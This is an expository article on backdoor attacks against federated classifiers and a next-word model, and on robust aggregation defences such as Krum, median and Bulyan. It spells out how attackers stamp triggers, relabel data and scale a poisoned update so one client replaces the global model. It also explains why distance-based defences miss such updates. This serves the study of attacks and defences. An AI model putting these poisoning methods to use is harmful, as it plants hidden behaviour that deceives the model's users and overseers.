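# Backdoor attacks on federated classifiers, and why the classic defences remain the baseline

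## Federated classifiers, triggers and target labels

An image classifier can sort ordinary photographs of cars, ships, dogs and birds as well as any other classifier of its size, and still apply the label "bird" to every picture that has a small patch of odd pixels in one corner. The patch is the trigger, "bird" is the target label, and the backdoor is the learned rule connecting them, which an attacker planted during training. Tests on ordinary photographs do not reveal the backdoor because the classifier behaves normally without the patch.

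In federated learning, many parties train one model together while each keeps its data private, and any one of them may be the attacker. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, planted a backdoor in a federated classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a pixel pattern and the target label was "bird". Ordinary data poisoning failed in their test and a stronger method worked, because of how federated learning puts a model together.

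### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning with phones in mind. The messages and photographs on people's phones would make good training data, but many are too private to upload. Each phone is a client, and a hospital or a company can be one too. A central server holds the global model, represented as a long list of numbers called weights. In each round, the server sends the current weights to some randomly chosen clients. Each of these clients trains the model for a few passes over its own data and returns the updated weights. The server averages them to produce the global model for the next round.

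Write $w_t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the clients in that round, and $n_k$ for the number of training examples on client $k$. The client's update $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the model it returns and the model it received. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

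The fractions add up to one, so adding the average update to the old model gives the same result as averaging the returned models.

Averaging neural networks does not always work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the result was bad. When both had started from the same weights, the average fitted the full training set better than either network alone. FedAvg starts every client in a round from the same weights.

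Averaging also makes the attacker's task harder. In a round with ten equally weighted clients, it scales a poisoned update to a tenth of its length and combines it with nine honest updates unrelated to the trigger. If weights depended on data set size, a malicious client could gain weight by claiming to have more data. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for federated backdoors, therefore gives every client the same weight.

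### Clients with different data

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are usually non-IID because, for example, one person photographs dogs and another cars. To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST's images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each of 100 clients two, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. FedAvg still learned the task, but slowly. In one configuration it took 173 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 18 when the images were shuffled first.

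Most experiments use a softer split. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), each client's class proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets the skew. For very large $\alpha$ every client has the same class mix, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero each client holds a single class. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes the Dirichlet split as common practice and uses $\alpha = 0.5$ for severe skew. Dao and colleagues also use 0.5, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues use 0.9.

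However, two papers with the same $\alpha$ may have tested quite different amounts of skew. The 2019 formula multiplies $\alpha$ by class shares that sum to one, so with ten equal classes each class gets a parameter of $\alpha/10$. The 2026 formula gives each class a parameter of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a class makes up 10% of a client's data on average under both formulas, but the standard deviation is about 24 percentage points under the 2019 formula and 12 under the 2026 one.

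The skew matters for backdoors because honest clients with different data return different updates, so an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual photographs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that, because federated learning exists to exploit varied data, the server should accept even local models that have low accuracy and are far from the global model.

### Stamped and relabelled images

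The basic method for planting a backdoor predates the federated attack. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network, or downloads a pretrained one, and checks it on a private set of test images before accepting it. Because the user fixes the network's design in advance, the attacker can't attach a second, smaller network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer, and has to hide the detector in the ordinary weights instead.

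Gu and colleagues did this through the training data. They took a random share of the MNIST images, stamped copies of them with a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies whatever label the attacker wanted. Then they added the copies to the clean training set and trained the network on the mixture. (That corner is dark in every clean MNIST image, so nothing sets off the backdoor by accident. Photographs are less obliging.)

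Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey, write the attacker's aim as a training loss with two parts. In slightly fuller notation it is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\varphi(x)),\, \tau(y)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from the label. $D$ holds the clean examples, and $D_p$ holds the examples the attacker poisons. The function $\varphi$ adds the trigger to an image, and $\tau$ replaces the true label with the attacker's. If the attacker labels every poisoned image "bird", $\tau(y)$ is "bird" for every $y$.

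The network learns the ordinary task from the first sum. It would learn very little from the second sum alone, because answering "bird" to everything already satisfies that sum. To satisfy both, the network must label a car without the patch as a car and a car with the patch as a bird. Only the patch separates the two cases, so the network has to learn to detect it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their pixel-pattern backdoor needed some 20,000 clean images in the attacker's training data. With far fewer, the model labelled most inputs as birds, with or without the patch.

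Gu and colleagues' attack worked almost perfectly on MNIST. They tested all 90 ways of making a network label one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the attacker's label. A user who checked accuracy on clean images would have accepted all of these networks. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

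Some first-layer filters in the networks they examined responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in a traffic-sign detector whose trigger was a sticker at varying sizes and angles, but groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. It also classified a real stop sign near their office, with a yellow Post-it note on it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, although they tested only one photograph of that one sign.

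### What the attacker controls

A malicious client in federated learning has less control over the finished model than the outside trainer in the work of Gu and colleagues, who decides every weight. The client contributes one update among several, then has to wait until the server selects it again. It still has more freedom than an attacker who can only add bad examples to a data set. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which later work largely follows, the attacker controls the data on one or a few clients, how those clients train (the learning rate, the number of passes and the loss) and the weights they return, and can change all of this from one round to the next. The attacker does not control the server's aggregation rule, the honest clients or when the server selects a client.

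The share of clients that the attacker controls varies widely between papers. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues it is 10%, which is ten to a thousand times the 0.01% to 1% that Nguyen and colleagues consider realistic. Papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's detector, following the principle in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule, so they test defences against a weaker attacker in this respect.

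The server never receives the training data, but it does receive the individual updates unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed the protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* because updates can leak private information. A next-word model, for example, often has weights that change only if the user has typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words the user typed.

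Secure aggregation masks each client's update so that the server learns only the sum. Suppose two clients hold the numbers 3 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. They privately agree on a random mask, say 40. One client adds the mask and sends 43, and the other subtracts it and sends 65. The server adds these to get 108, which reduces to 8, the correct sum. It can't learn anything about either client's number from 43 or 65 alone. In the real protocol, every pair of clients shares such masks for every entry of the update, and further steps repair the sum when clients drop out midway.

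Bonawitz and colleagues assume that the clients follow the protocol honestly and treat the server as the party under suspicion. In a backdoor attack the malicious party is a client, and secure aggregation shields it from the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server can neither detect a malicious model inside the sum nor find out who sent it. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a quantum version of secure aggregation, lists the same limitation. Defences that compare clients' updates need the server to receive each update in the clear, which the benchmark of Dao and colleagues allows.

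### Kinds of trigger, and which inputs change label

The corner patch is a pixel-pattern trigger, and it is also a fixed-pattern trigger if the attacker chooses the pattern in advance and leaves it unchanged. It can go on any picture, but someone has to add it to both the training data and the picture to be misclassified. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw this as a drawback, because someone who can edit the picture at test time could instead apply an adversarial perturbation, a calculated change that fools an unmodified model, and skip the poisoning. Gu and colleagues had partly answered this objection a year earlier by noting that a backdoor lets the attacker choose the trigger freely, including one that attracts little notice.

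A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself, so the image needs no editing. Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of vertically striped walls, and the backdoored model was to label them all as birds. CIFAR-10 has only 30, 21 and 12 such pictures, respectively. They kept three of each kind for testing and gave the rest to the attacker. They report that the backdoor can still be implanted when honest clients have similar pictures, but it does not last as long.

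Rare real inputs can also act as the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues cite an example from later work on edge-case backdoors, in which the attacker labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck". Honest clients rarely have such photographs, so their training does little to correct the label.

The attacker also chooses which classes the backdoor affects. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger sends an input of any class to the target label, as with the corner patch and the birds. A one-to-one attack changes only one source class. For instance, it might turn cars into birds, while a patched ship should still be classified as a ship. Gu and colleagues' attacks on 90 digit pairs were one-to-one. They also tried an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger raised each digit's label by one, and the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered digits. Most federated experiments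 are all-to-one, but Dao and colleagues point out that *Neurotoxin* (2022), an influential attack designed to last, used a one-to-one test.

### One round or many

In a single-shot attack, the malicious client takes part in only one round. Averaging dilutes its update, so it usually enlarges the update before sending it, as in the model-replacement attack of 2018. In a multi-shot attack, malicious clients poison repeatedly over many rounds. Dao and colleagues had theirs poison whenever the server picked them during a 300-round window. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten picked per round, each round includes one malicious client on average, and about a third of the rounds include none. Other papers bring in an attacker at a fixed interval, or select all attackers in every round of the attack. Selecting all attackers every round makes the attack much easier than random selection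 does, and a success rate measured under one schedule does not apply to another.

### Measuring success

The main measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a critical review of federated attacks that spread the work over several clients, defines it as the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label. If the target label is "bird" and 1,000 test images are spread evenly over the ten classes, the 900 images of other classes count. If the model labels 720 of those 900 "bird" once the patch is added, the ASR is 720/900, or 80%.

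Unless real birds are excluded, a model with no backdoor appears to have a weak one. For simplicity, the table assumes that both models recognise every real bird and that the clean model never mistakes anything else for a bird.

| Model | Non-birds labelled "bird" (of 900) | Birds labelled "bird" (of 100) | ASR | Figure if all 1,000 images count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 100 | 0% | 10% |
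| Backdoored | 720 | 100 | 80% | 82% |

The error hardly matters for a strong backdoor, but it does matter when a defence has brought the rate down to 10%, which may mean that a tenth of the attacks still succeed or that none do. In the pixel-pattern experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the rate for ordinary data poisoning stayed at 10%. They correctly read this as complete failure, since a tenth of the images really are birds. Later retests found other errors in how papers measure ASR.

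The number of different inputs used to measure a success rate also matters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each semantic backdoor on 1,000 images, but these were rotated and cropped versions of three held-back pictures. A rate near 100% on three cars is weaker evidence than the same rate on 900 unrelated photographs. One-to-one attacks also reduce the number of relevant test inputs. If the attack turns cars into birds, only the 100 cars in the example count.

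Main accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Papers normally report it beside the ASR, because a large drop in main accuracy would reveal a backdoor or make a defence useless.

Attacks also differ in how long the backdoor lasts after the attacker has left and honest clients continue training. Dao and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the end of the attack during which the ASR stays above 50%. In one test in *Neurotoxin*, with an attacker in every second round, the lifespan was 51 rounds, compared with 11 for the comparison attack. Dao and colleagues trained for 300 rounds after the attack, so a lifespan of 299 in their tables means that the backdoor outlasted the experiment.

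Lian and colleagues argue that a high ASR during poisoning does not show that a backdoor will persist, because the attacker is still refreshing it. Of the nineteen studies they reviewed, twelve reported no period of training with only honest clients.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

In this literature "baseline" often means the undefended run, in which the server uses plain FedAvg. A defence's result means little without it. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, Dao and colleagues tried an attack that splits the trigger among clients. The ASR was 0.2% under FedAvg and 0.1% under Krum, a 2017 defence that selects one update and discards the rest. This is no evidence for Krum, because there was no working backdoor to remove. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed pattern, the ASR was 58.2% under FedAvg and 5.1% under Krum, which is some evidence that Krum helped.

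"Baseline" can also mean the established defences that a new attack has to beat: Krum, the median, norm clipping, FLAME and others, each a way for the server to select, trim, shrink or filter the updates. An attack with an ASR of 95% against the undefended baseline has shown that it can plant a backdoor. Whether it can do so against a server that resists is a matter for the baseline defences, and the answer depends on which of them the experimenters chose and how well they set them up. (Attack papers sometimes call an older attack their baseline as well. For Bagdasaryan and colleagues it was ordinary data poisoning.)

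Even the undefended run varies between papers. Dao and colleagues found that some papers weight clients by the size of their data while others weight them equally, and that papers use different server learning rates, which scale the average update before the server adds it to the model. In their own tests, a higher rate made the backdoor take hold faster during the attack and fade faster afterwards.

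## Aggregation rules designed for faulty machines, 2017 to 2019

Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, Bulyan and the geometric median are the oldest defences that later papers use as baselines. They were designed to keep distributed training working when some machines send wrong numbers, not to stop backdoors, and the proofs and experiments in the original papers involve no trigger or target label.

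### Byzantine faults

Engineers often spread the training of a large model over many machines, called workers. In each round, every worker uses a sample of the data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the training error rises fastest. A server averages these estimates and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A worker may crash, or it may keep running and send nonsense. Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

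If four honest workers send updates of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for one weight of the model, the mean is 1.025. If an attacker adds a fifth update of 10, the mean rises to 2.82. An attacker who knows the other four values can set the mean to any number, for example to exactly 3 by sending 10.9. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that every weighted average that gives each update a nonzero weight has this weakness. One Byzantine worker is enough to stop the training from converging to model weights where the error no longer falls.

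The proofs in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) assume worst-case attackers, who know the server's rule, see what the honest workers send and can cooperate. The published version also lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local data sets as causes of faults. A worker with unusual data therefore counts as faulty, though in federated learning it would be an ordinary client.

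### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues showed that replacing the average with the single update that has the smallest total squared distance to all the others works against one attacker but fails against two. One attacker can send a value so remote that it pulls the average of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other can submit an update at that average, which the rule then selects. A safer method is to keep the group of $n-f$ updates that lie closest together, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ the number of attackers, but this requires examining every possible group of that size, and there are about 17 trillion for 100 updates and ten attackers.

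Krum (the name is that of a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire) combines the two ideas cheaply. It gives each update a score based only on its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2 .$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the update from worker $i$, and $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The server must set $f$ in advance by guessing how many attackers there could be.

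With five updates and one assumed attacker, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 1.1 are 1.0 and 1.3, so its score is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. The next lowest score is 0.10, for 1.0, and the attacker's update, 10, scores about 155. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, which is 1.1.

The guarantee has three conditions. First, $n$ must be greater than $2f+2$, so one attacker requires at least five workers. Second, the honest gradient estimates must be independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient $g$. The third condition limits the noise in those estimates. If $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical length of an honest worker's error, with $d$ the number of weights, then

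$$r = \frac{\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\|g\|} < 1,$$

where $\eta$ is a factor that depends only on $n$ and $f$. Under these conditions the expected output of Krum satisfies

$$\langle \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Krum}],\, g \rangle \;\ge\; (1-r)\,\|g\|^2 > 0 .$$

In words, the output on average points in roughly the right direction, and training makes progress. (A further part of the guarantee keeps the output from varying too wildly.)

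The noise condition is strict. It requires the true gradient to be longer than a typical honest error by a factor $\eta$, which the paper's formula puts at about 4.8 for ten workers with one attacker and about 9.1 for ten with three. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. The convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that the weights reach a region where the error surface is almost flat.

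The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Krum avoids the attackers' updates, and much of the proof covers the case where it selects a Byzantine one. To be selected, such an update must score at least as low as every honest one, and Blanchard and colleagues used this to show that it can't be far from the honest updates. An attacker's update that closely resembles an honest one is harmless if the goal is for training to converge.

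Using one update out of $n$ wastes the work of the other honest workers. In the preprint's version of Multi-Krum, the server runs Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, until it has $m$ winners to average. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for this version, provided that $n-m$ exceeds $2f+2$. They also suggested computing the scores once and averaging the $m$ lowest-scoring updates, which takes less computation, but left the proof open. *PIRATE* (2019), a design for distributed learning over 5G networks, uses the name Multi-Krum for this one-pass version. In the example, with $m=3$, it averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and returns 1.13. A convergence proof followed in 2019, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) again examines the robustness of Multi-Krum.

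### The median and the trimmed mean, one weight at a time

Krum treats an update as a single point in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat every weight separately. The coordinate-wise median sets each weight of the combined update to the median of the values the workers sent for it:

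$$u_k = \mathrm{median}\{\Delta_{1,k}, \dots, \Delta_{n,k}\}.$$

The trimmed mean drops a share $b$ of the values at each end and averages what is left:

$$u_k = \frac{1}{(1-2b)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x ,$$

where $U_k$ contains the remaining values for weight $k$. In the example the median is 1.1. Trimming one value from each end ($b = 0.2$) removes 0.7 and 10, and the other three average 1.13. With either rule, neighbouring weights of the combined update may come from different workers, so the result need not resemble any update that a worker sent.

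Yin and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy robustness has to cost. Suppose that each of $n$ machines holds $s$ examples, all drawn from the same distribution, and that a share $q$ of the machines is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses, whose error surface is a single bowl, they showed that no method can get closer to the best weights than roughly

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}},$$

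leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of weights. The first term is the damage that Byzantine machines can always do, and the second is ordinary sampling error. The trimmed mean achieves this rate if $b$ is at least $q$ and not much larger, so the server needs an upper bound on the share of attackers. The median works without one but adds an error of order $1/s$, which matters when machines hold few examples. The assumptions differ too: the trimmed mean needs gradients with thin tails, while for the median it is enough that they have bounded variance and are not too skewed.

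Yin and colleagues' experiments came closer to a backdoor than their theory did, because the Byzantine machines trained on wrong labels. They divided MNIST among 40 machines and, on two of them, replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$, so that a 0 became a 9. Those two machines computed their gradients normally and sent moderate values. A simple classifier trained with the mean reached 76.8% test accuracy, compared with 88.0% when no machine was faulty. The median raised accuracy to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%. These figures are all main accuracy. The attack had no trigger to measure, since it changed the label of every image on the two machines and so damaged the ordinary task.

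Large models are harder for both rules. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the rules as simple, fast and good in low dimensions, but not optimal in how their error depends on the number of weights, $d$. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error due to attackers can exceed the optimum by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ without the assumptions of Yin and colleagues about skewness and tails. For a model with a million weights, that factor is 1,000.

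### Bulyan

A large number of weights is also a problem for Krum. Honest updates differ slightly in every weight, and across a million weights these differences add up to a large distance. An update that agrees with the others almost everywhere can therefore be far off in one weight without being farther away overall than an honest update. The possible error in that one weight grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights.

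El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, concluded that "convergence is not enough". Training can settle at many points on a neural network's error surface, and some of these points give useless models. An attacker who stays within Krum's tolerance can steer training towards one of them without violating the convergence theorem.

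Their remedy, Bulyan, first selects whole updates and then works weight by weight. *FedGraM* (2025), a paper on a later defence, restates the two steps in federated terms. In the first, the server applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the update closest to the rule's output into a selected set, until the set holds $\theta = n-2f$ updates. In the second, it takes the median of the selected values for each weight $k$ and averages the $\theta - 2f$ values nearest to that median:

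$$u_k = \frac{1}{\theta-2f} \sum_{x \in M_k} x ,$$

where $M_k$ contains those nearest values. An update that passes the first step on total distance can't bring a wild value in a single weight through the second.

Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f+3$ updates to tolerate $f$ attackers. One attacker therefore requires seven updates, so Bulyan can't run on the five in the example. Suppose there are seven, and the five it selects have the values 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10 for some weight. The median is 1.1, and Bulyan averages the three values nearest to it (1.0, 1.1 and 1.3) to get 1.13.

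### The geometric median

All the rules so far require the server to examine each update, which secure aggregation prevents. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, designed a rule for federated learning from the start and made it compatible with secure aggregation. They called it RFA. It replaces the average with the geometric median, the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of distances

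$$\sum_{k} a_k \,\|z - w_k\| ,$$

where $w_k$ is the model that client $k$ returns and $a_k$ is its share of the data. The ordinary mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a remote point pulls on it in proportion to its distance. With unsquared distances, a point a hundred units away pulls no harder than a point one unit away, and the result stays bounded as long as corrupted clients hold less than half of the total weight. In one dimension the geometric median with equal weights is the ordinary median, so in the example it is 1.1.

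The geometric median has no general formula, but the server can approximate it by repeated averaging. The server sends out a guess $z$, and each client divides its weight $a_k$ by its distance from $z$, with a small floor on the distance to avoid dividing by zero. Secure aggregation then returns the newly weighted average as the next guess. Starting from the mean of 2.82 in the example, three passes give 1.57, 1.23 and 1.20, approaching 1.1. Pillutla and colleagues found three passes sufficient in their experiments, which required three times as much communication as FedAvg.

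The clients compute the new weights themselves, so they have to do it honestly. A client may poison its data or return an arbitrary model, but it must then follow the averaging procedure. Pillutla and colleagues therefore exclude fully Byzantine clients from their threat model, and they prove that no method built only from secure averages can withstand such clients.

They tested RFA on recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. In one experiment, corrupted clients trained on photographic negatives or reversed text. RFA was more accurate than FedAvg for a linear model and about as accurate for the neural networks. In a harsher experiment, the corrupted clients chose updates that reversed the sign of the average. FedAvg diverged in nearly every such case, while RFA still converged. Like Yin and colleagues, they measured accuracy on ordinary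 test data.

### An attacker who sends 1.08

So far the attacker in the example has sent an absurd value. The second column below gives the results when it sends 1.08 instead. Multi-Krum keeps three updates, and the trimmed mean drops one value from each end.

| Rule | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.82 | 1.04 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 1.06 |
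| Krum | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | 1.08 |

The median, Krum and the geometric median all return the attacker's own value. By the standards of the original problem this is acceptable, since 1.08 lies well within the honest range for this weight. But a backdoor is a pattern across very many weights, each of which can look reasonable by itself. These rules measure how far an update is from the other updates. They do not run the model, so they cannot detect how an update changes the model's output on a picture with a patch in the corner.

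Krum carries the risk that an attacker's update, if selected, becomes the whole result, whereas under FedAvg it would count for only a fifth in this example. This matters for the model-replacement attack of 2018. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) found that malicious updates that stay within the normal spread of honest ones can pass such rules, including Bulyan, and still do damage.

### The guarantees in a federated setting

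Each guarantee holds only up to a certain number of attackers among the updates the server combines, and a federated server usually picks the clients that send them at random from a larger population. In the benchmark of Dao and colleagues, ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten clients per round. With ten updates, Krum's condition allows at most three attackers and Bulyan's allows one. Four or more malicious clients are expected in 0.8% of rounds, or two to three rounds in 300, so Krum almost always stays within its limit. But 26% of rounds are expected to contain two or more, which is too many for Bulyan.

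The convergence theorem for RFA accounts for random client selection, but it requires many clients per round. In an example from Pillutla and colleagues, with a quarter of clients corrupted, 3.3 million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, it requires about 700. With a tenth of clients corrupted, 300 rounds and the same chance of failure, their formula still gives more than 140. The theorem therefore does not cover rounds with only ten clients, though RFA may still work well in them.

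A more basic difficulty is that honest clients have different data. The theorems for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean assume that honest workers draw from one distribution, and *A Little Is Enough* notes that defences in distributed learning generally shared this assumption. Pillutla and colleagues also make it in their convergence theorem, which covers only least-squares problems, not neural networks. Their second result drops the assumption, but its bound on the model's error grows with the square of the distance between the best model and the farthest honest client's model, so the bound is loose when clients' data differ widely. *PIRATE* remarks that existing Byzantine-tolerant methods mostly work poorly on federated data for this reason.

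Suppose only two of ten honest clients have pictures of the digit seven. For some weight that helps to recognise sevens, those two return 1 and the other eight return 0. The mean is 0.2, so the model learns a little about sevens. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if it drops the two highest and two lowest values. Krum, applied to this weight alone and set to assume two attackers, also returns 0. So even without an attack, all three rules discard what the two clients learned about sevens.

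The same arithmetic explains why these rules can stop some backdoors. If the two clients are malicious and the weight helps to recognise a trigger, the median discards their change to it as well. This is probably part of why Krum did well against the fixed-pattern attack in the benchmark of Dao and colleagues. But the rules work by rejecting unusual updates, so they also suppress rare honest data and do little against a backdoor whose update looks ordinary.

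The theorems for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean also assume that each worker sends one gradient per round, computed at the current weights. But a federated client trains for many steps before it replies, and the sum of those steps is not an unbiased estimate of the gradient at the starting point, even if every client has similar data. Pillutla and colleagues treat combining models and combining gradients as different problems, and RFA combines models.

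Even if a federated system met every assumption, the guarantees would still concern convergence on the ordinary task. For a strongly convex loss, Yin and colleagues bound the distance between the trained weights and the best ones, and a tight enough bound would rule out a backdoor. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and the corresponding theorem guarantees only that the gradient of the error on ordinary data becomes small at some point in training. Ordinary data contain no triggers, so a backdoored network can meet that condition as well as a clean one. The backdoored digit classifiers of Gu and colleagues were almost as accurate on clean images as a clean network, which shows how little a backdoor needs to affect the error on ordinary data.

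## One client replaces the global model, 2018

A malicious client can try the attack of Gu and colleagues by mixing stamped and relabelled images into its own data, training as the server instructs and returning the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this as their comparison attack. It worked poorly because the server averages the poisoned update with many honest ones, and later rounds of honest training overwrite what is left of the backdoor.

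A weight that helps the network detect the trigger might be 2.0 in the global model and rise to 2.3 in the attacker's copy after training on stamped images. If each update counts for one hundredth, the global weight rises only to 2.003. The honest clients in the next round have no stamped images, so nothing in their training preserves even this small change, and the attacker may wait many rounds before the server selects it again.

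Poisoning a client's training data can fail even when that client takes part in every round. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried to make a clothing classifier mislabel one particular image. Their malicious client trained alongside nine honest ones, and they added up to 1,000 copies of the image, with the wrong label, to its data. The attack never succeeded, although earlier work had needed only about 50 poisoned examples to mislead a network trained in one place in the same way.

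### Solving for the poisoned update

The server's rule is simple arithmetic, so an attacker who knows how much each update counts can work backwards from the model it wants. The version of federated averaging that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + c \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k, \qquad c = \frac{\eta}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of clients in the whole system and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. In their image experiments $N$ was 100 and $\eta$ was 1, so each update counted for one hundredth although only ten clients took part in a round. An ordinary average of ten updates would make $c$ one tenth.

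Let $x$ be the backdoored model that the attacker has trained, and $\Delta_a$ the update it should send. Setting $w_{t+1} = x$ and solving gives

$$\Delta_a = \frac{x - w_t}{c} - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{x - w_t}{c}.$$

The attacker doesn't know the honest updates in the remaining sum, so it ignores them, on the grounds that the honest deviations roughly cancel near convergence. By then the clients have learned what their data have in common, and each pulls the model towards what is peculiar to its own. The attacker then only has to multiply its own change by $1/c$. In the example, it must send its difference of 0.3 as 30. The server takes one hundredth of 30, adds it to 2.0 and gets 2.3. The same happens to every other weight, so the attacker's model replaces the global one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this method model replacement.

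The assumed cancellation doesn't always happen. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that the honest deviations did not cancel during training in their experiments. They tuned the factor instead of using its full value, and it had to be larger when the clients' data were more alike.

If the honest updates don't cancel out, their effect on the attack depends on $c$. Suppose nine honest clients all lower the weight by 0.1. When $c$ is one hundredth, the result is 2.291 instead of 2.3, which hardly matters. With an ordinary average of ten updates, the attacker sends 3, and the honest clients bring the result down to 2.21, undoing 30% of the attacker's change. Wu and colleagues used an ordinary average over all clients.

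Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that, in a word-prediction model trained for 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. They attribute this to the combined honest update, which is large while the clients are all still learning the same common patterns.

### Car photographs and Reddit posts

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, divided among 100 clients, with ten selected at random in each round. The model was a small version of ResNet18, a standard image network, and honest clients trained it for two passes over their data. The triggers were three features of the car images (green paint, racing stripes and striped walls), and the target label was "bird". A malicious client had 640 ordinary images, as many as an honest one, plus the cars with the trigger. It put 20 backdoor images into each batch of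 64 and trained for six passes at a lower learning rate than the honest clients.

The second task was to predict the next word in a sentence, as a phone keyboard does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues took Reddit posts from November 2017, treated each user as a client and kept those with 150 to 500 posts. That left 83,293 clients, and the server picked 100 of them per round. The trigger was the beginning of a sentence and the target was the word to follow it, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Each update again had a weight of about one hundredth, which is close to an ordinary average when 100 clients take part.

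In the single-shot test, the server ran five clean rounds, selected one malicious client once, and then ran 95 more rounds with honest clients. The backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100% on both tasks and then gradually declined. The attack had no effect on main accuracy. Data poisoning alone did not plant the backdoor in this test.

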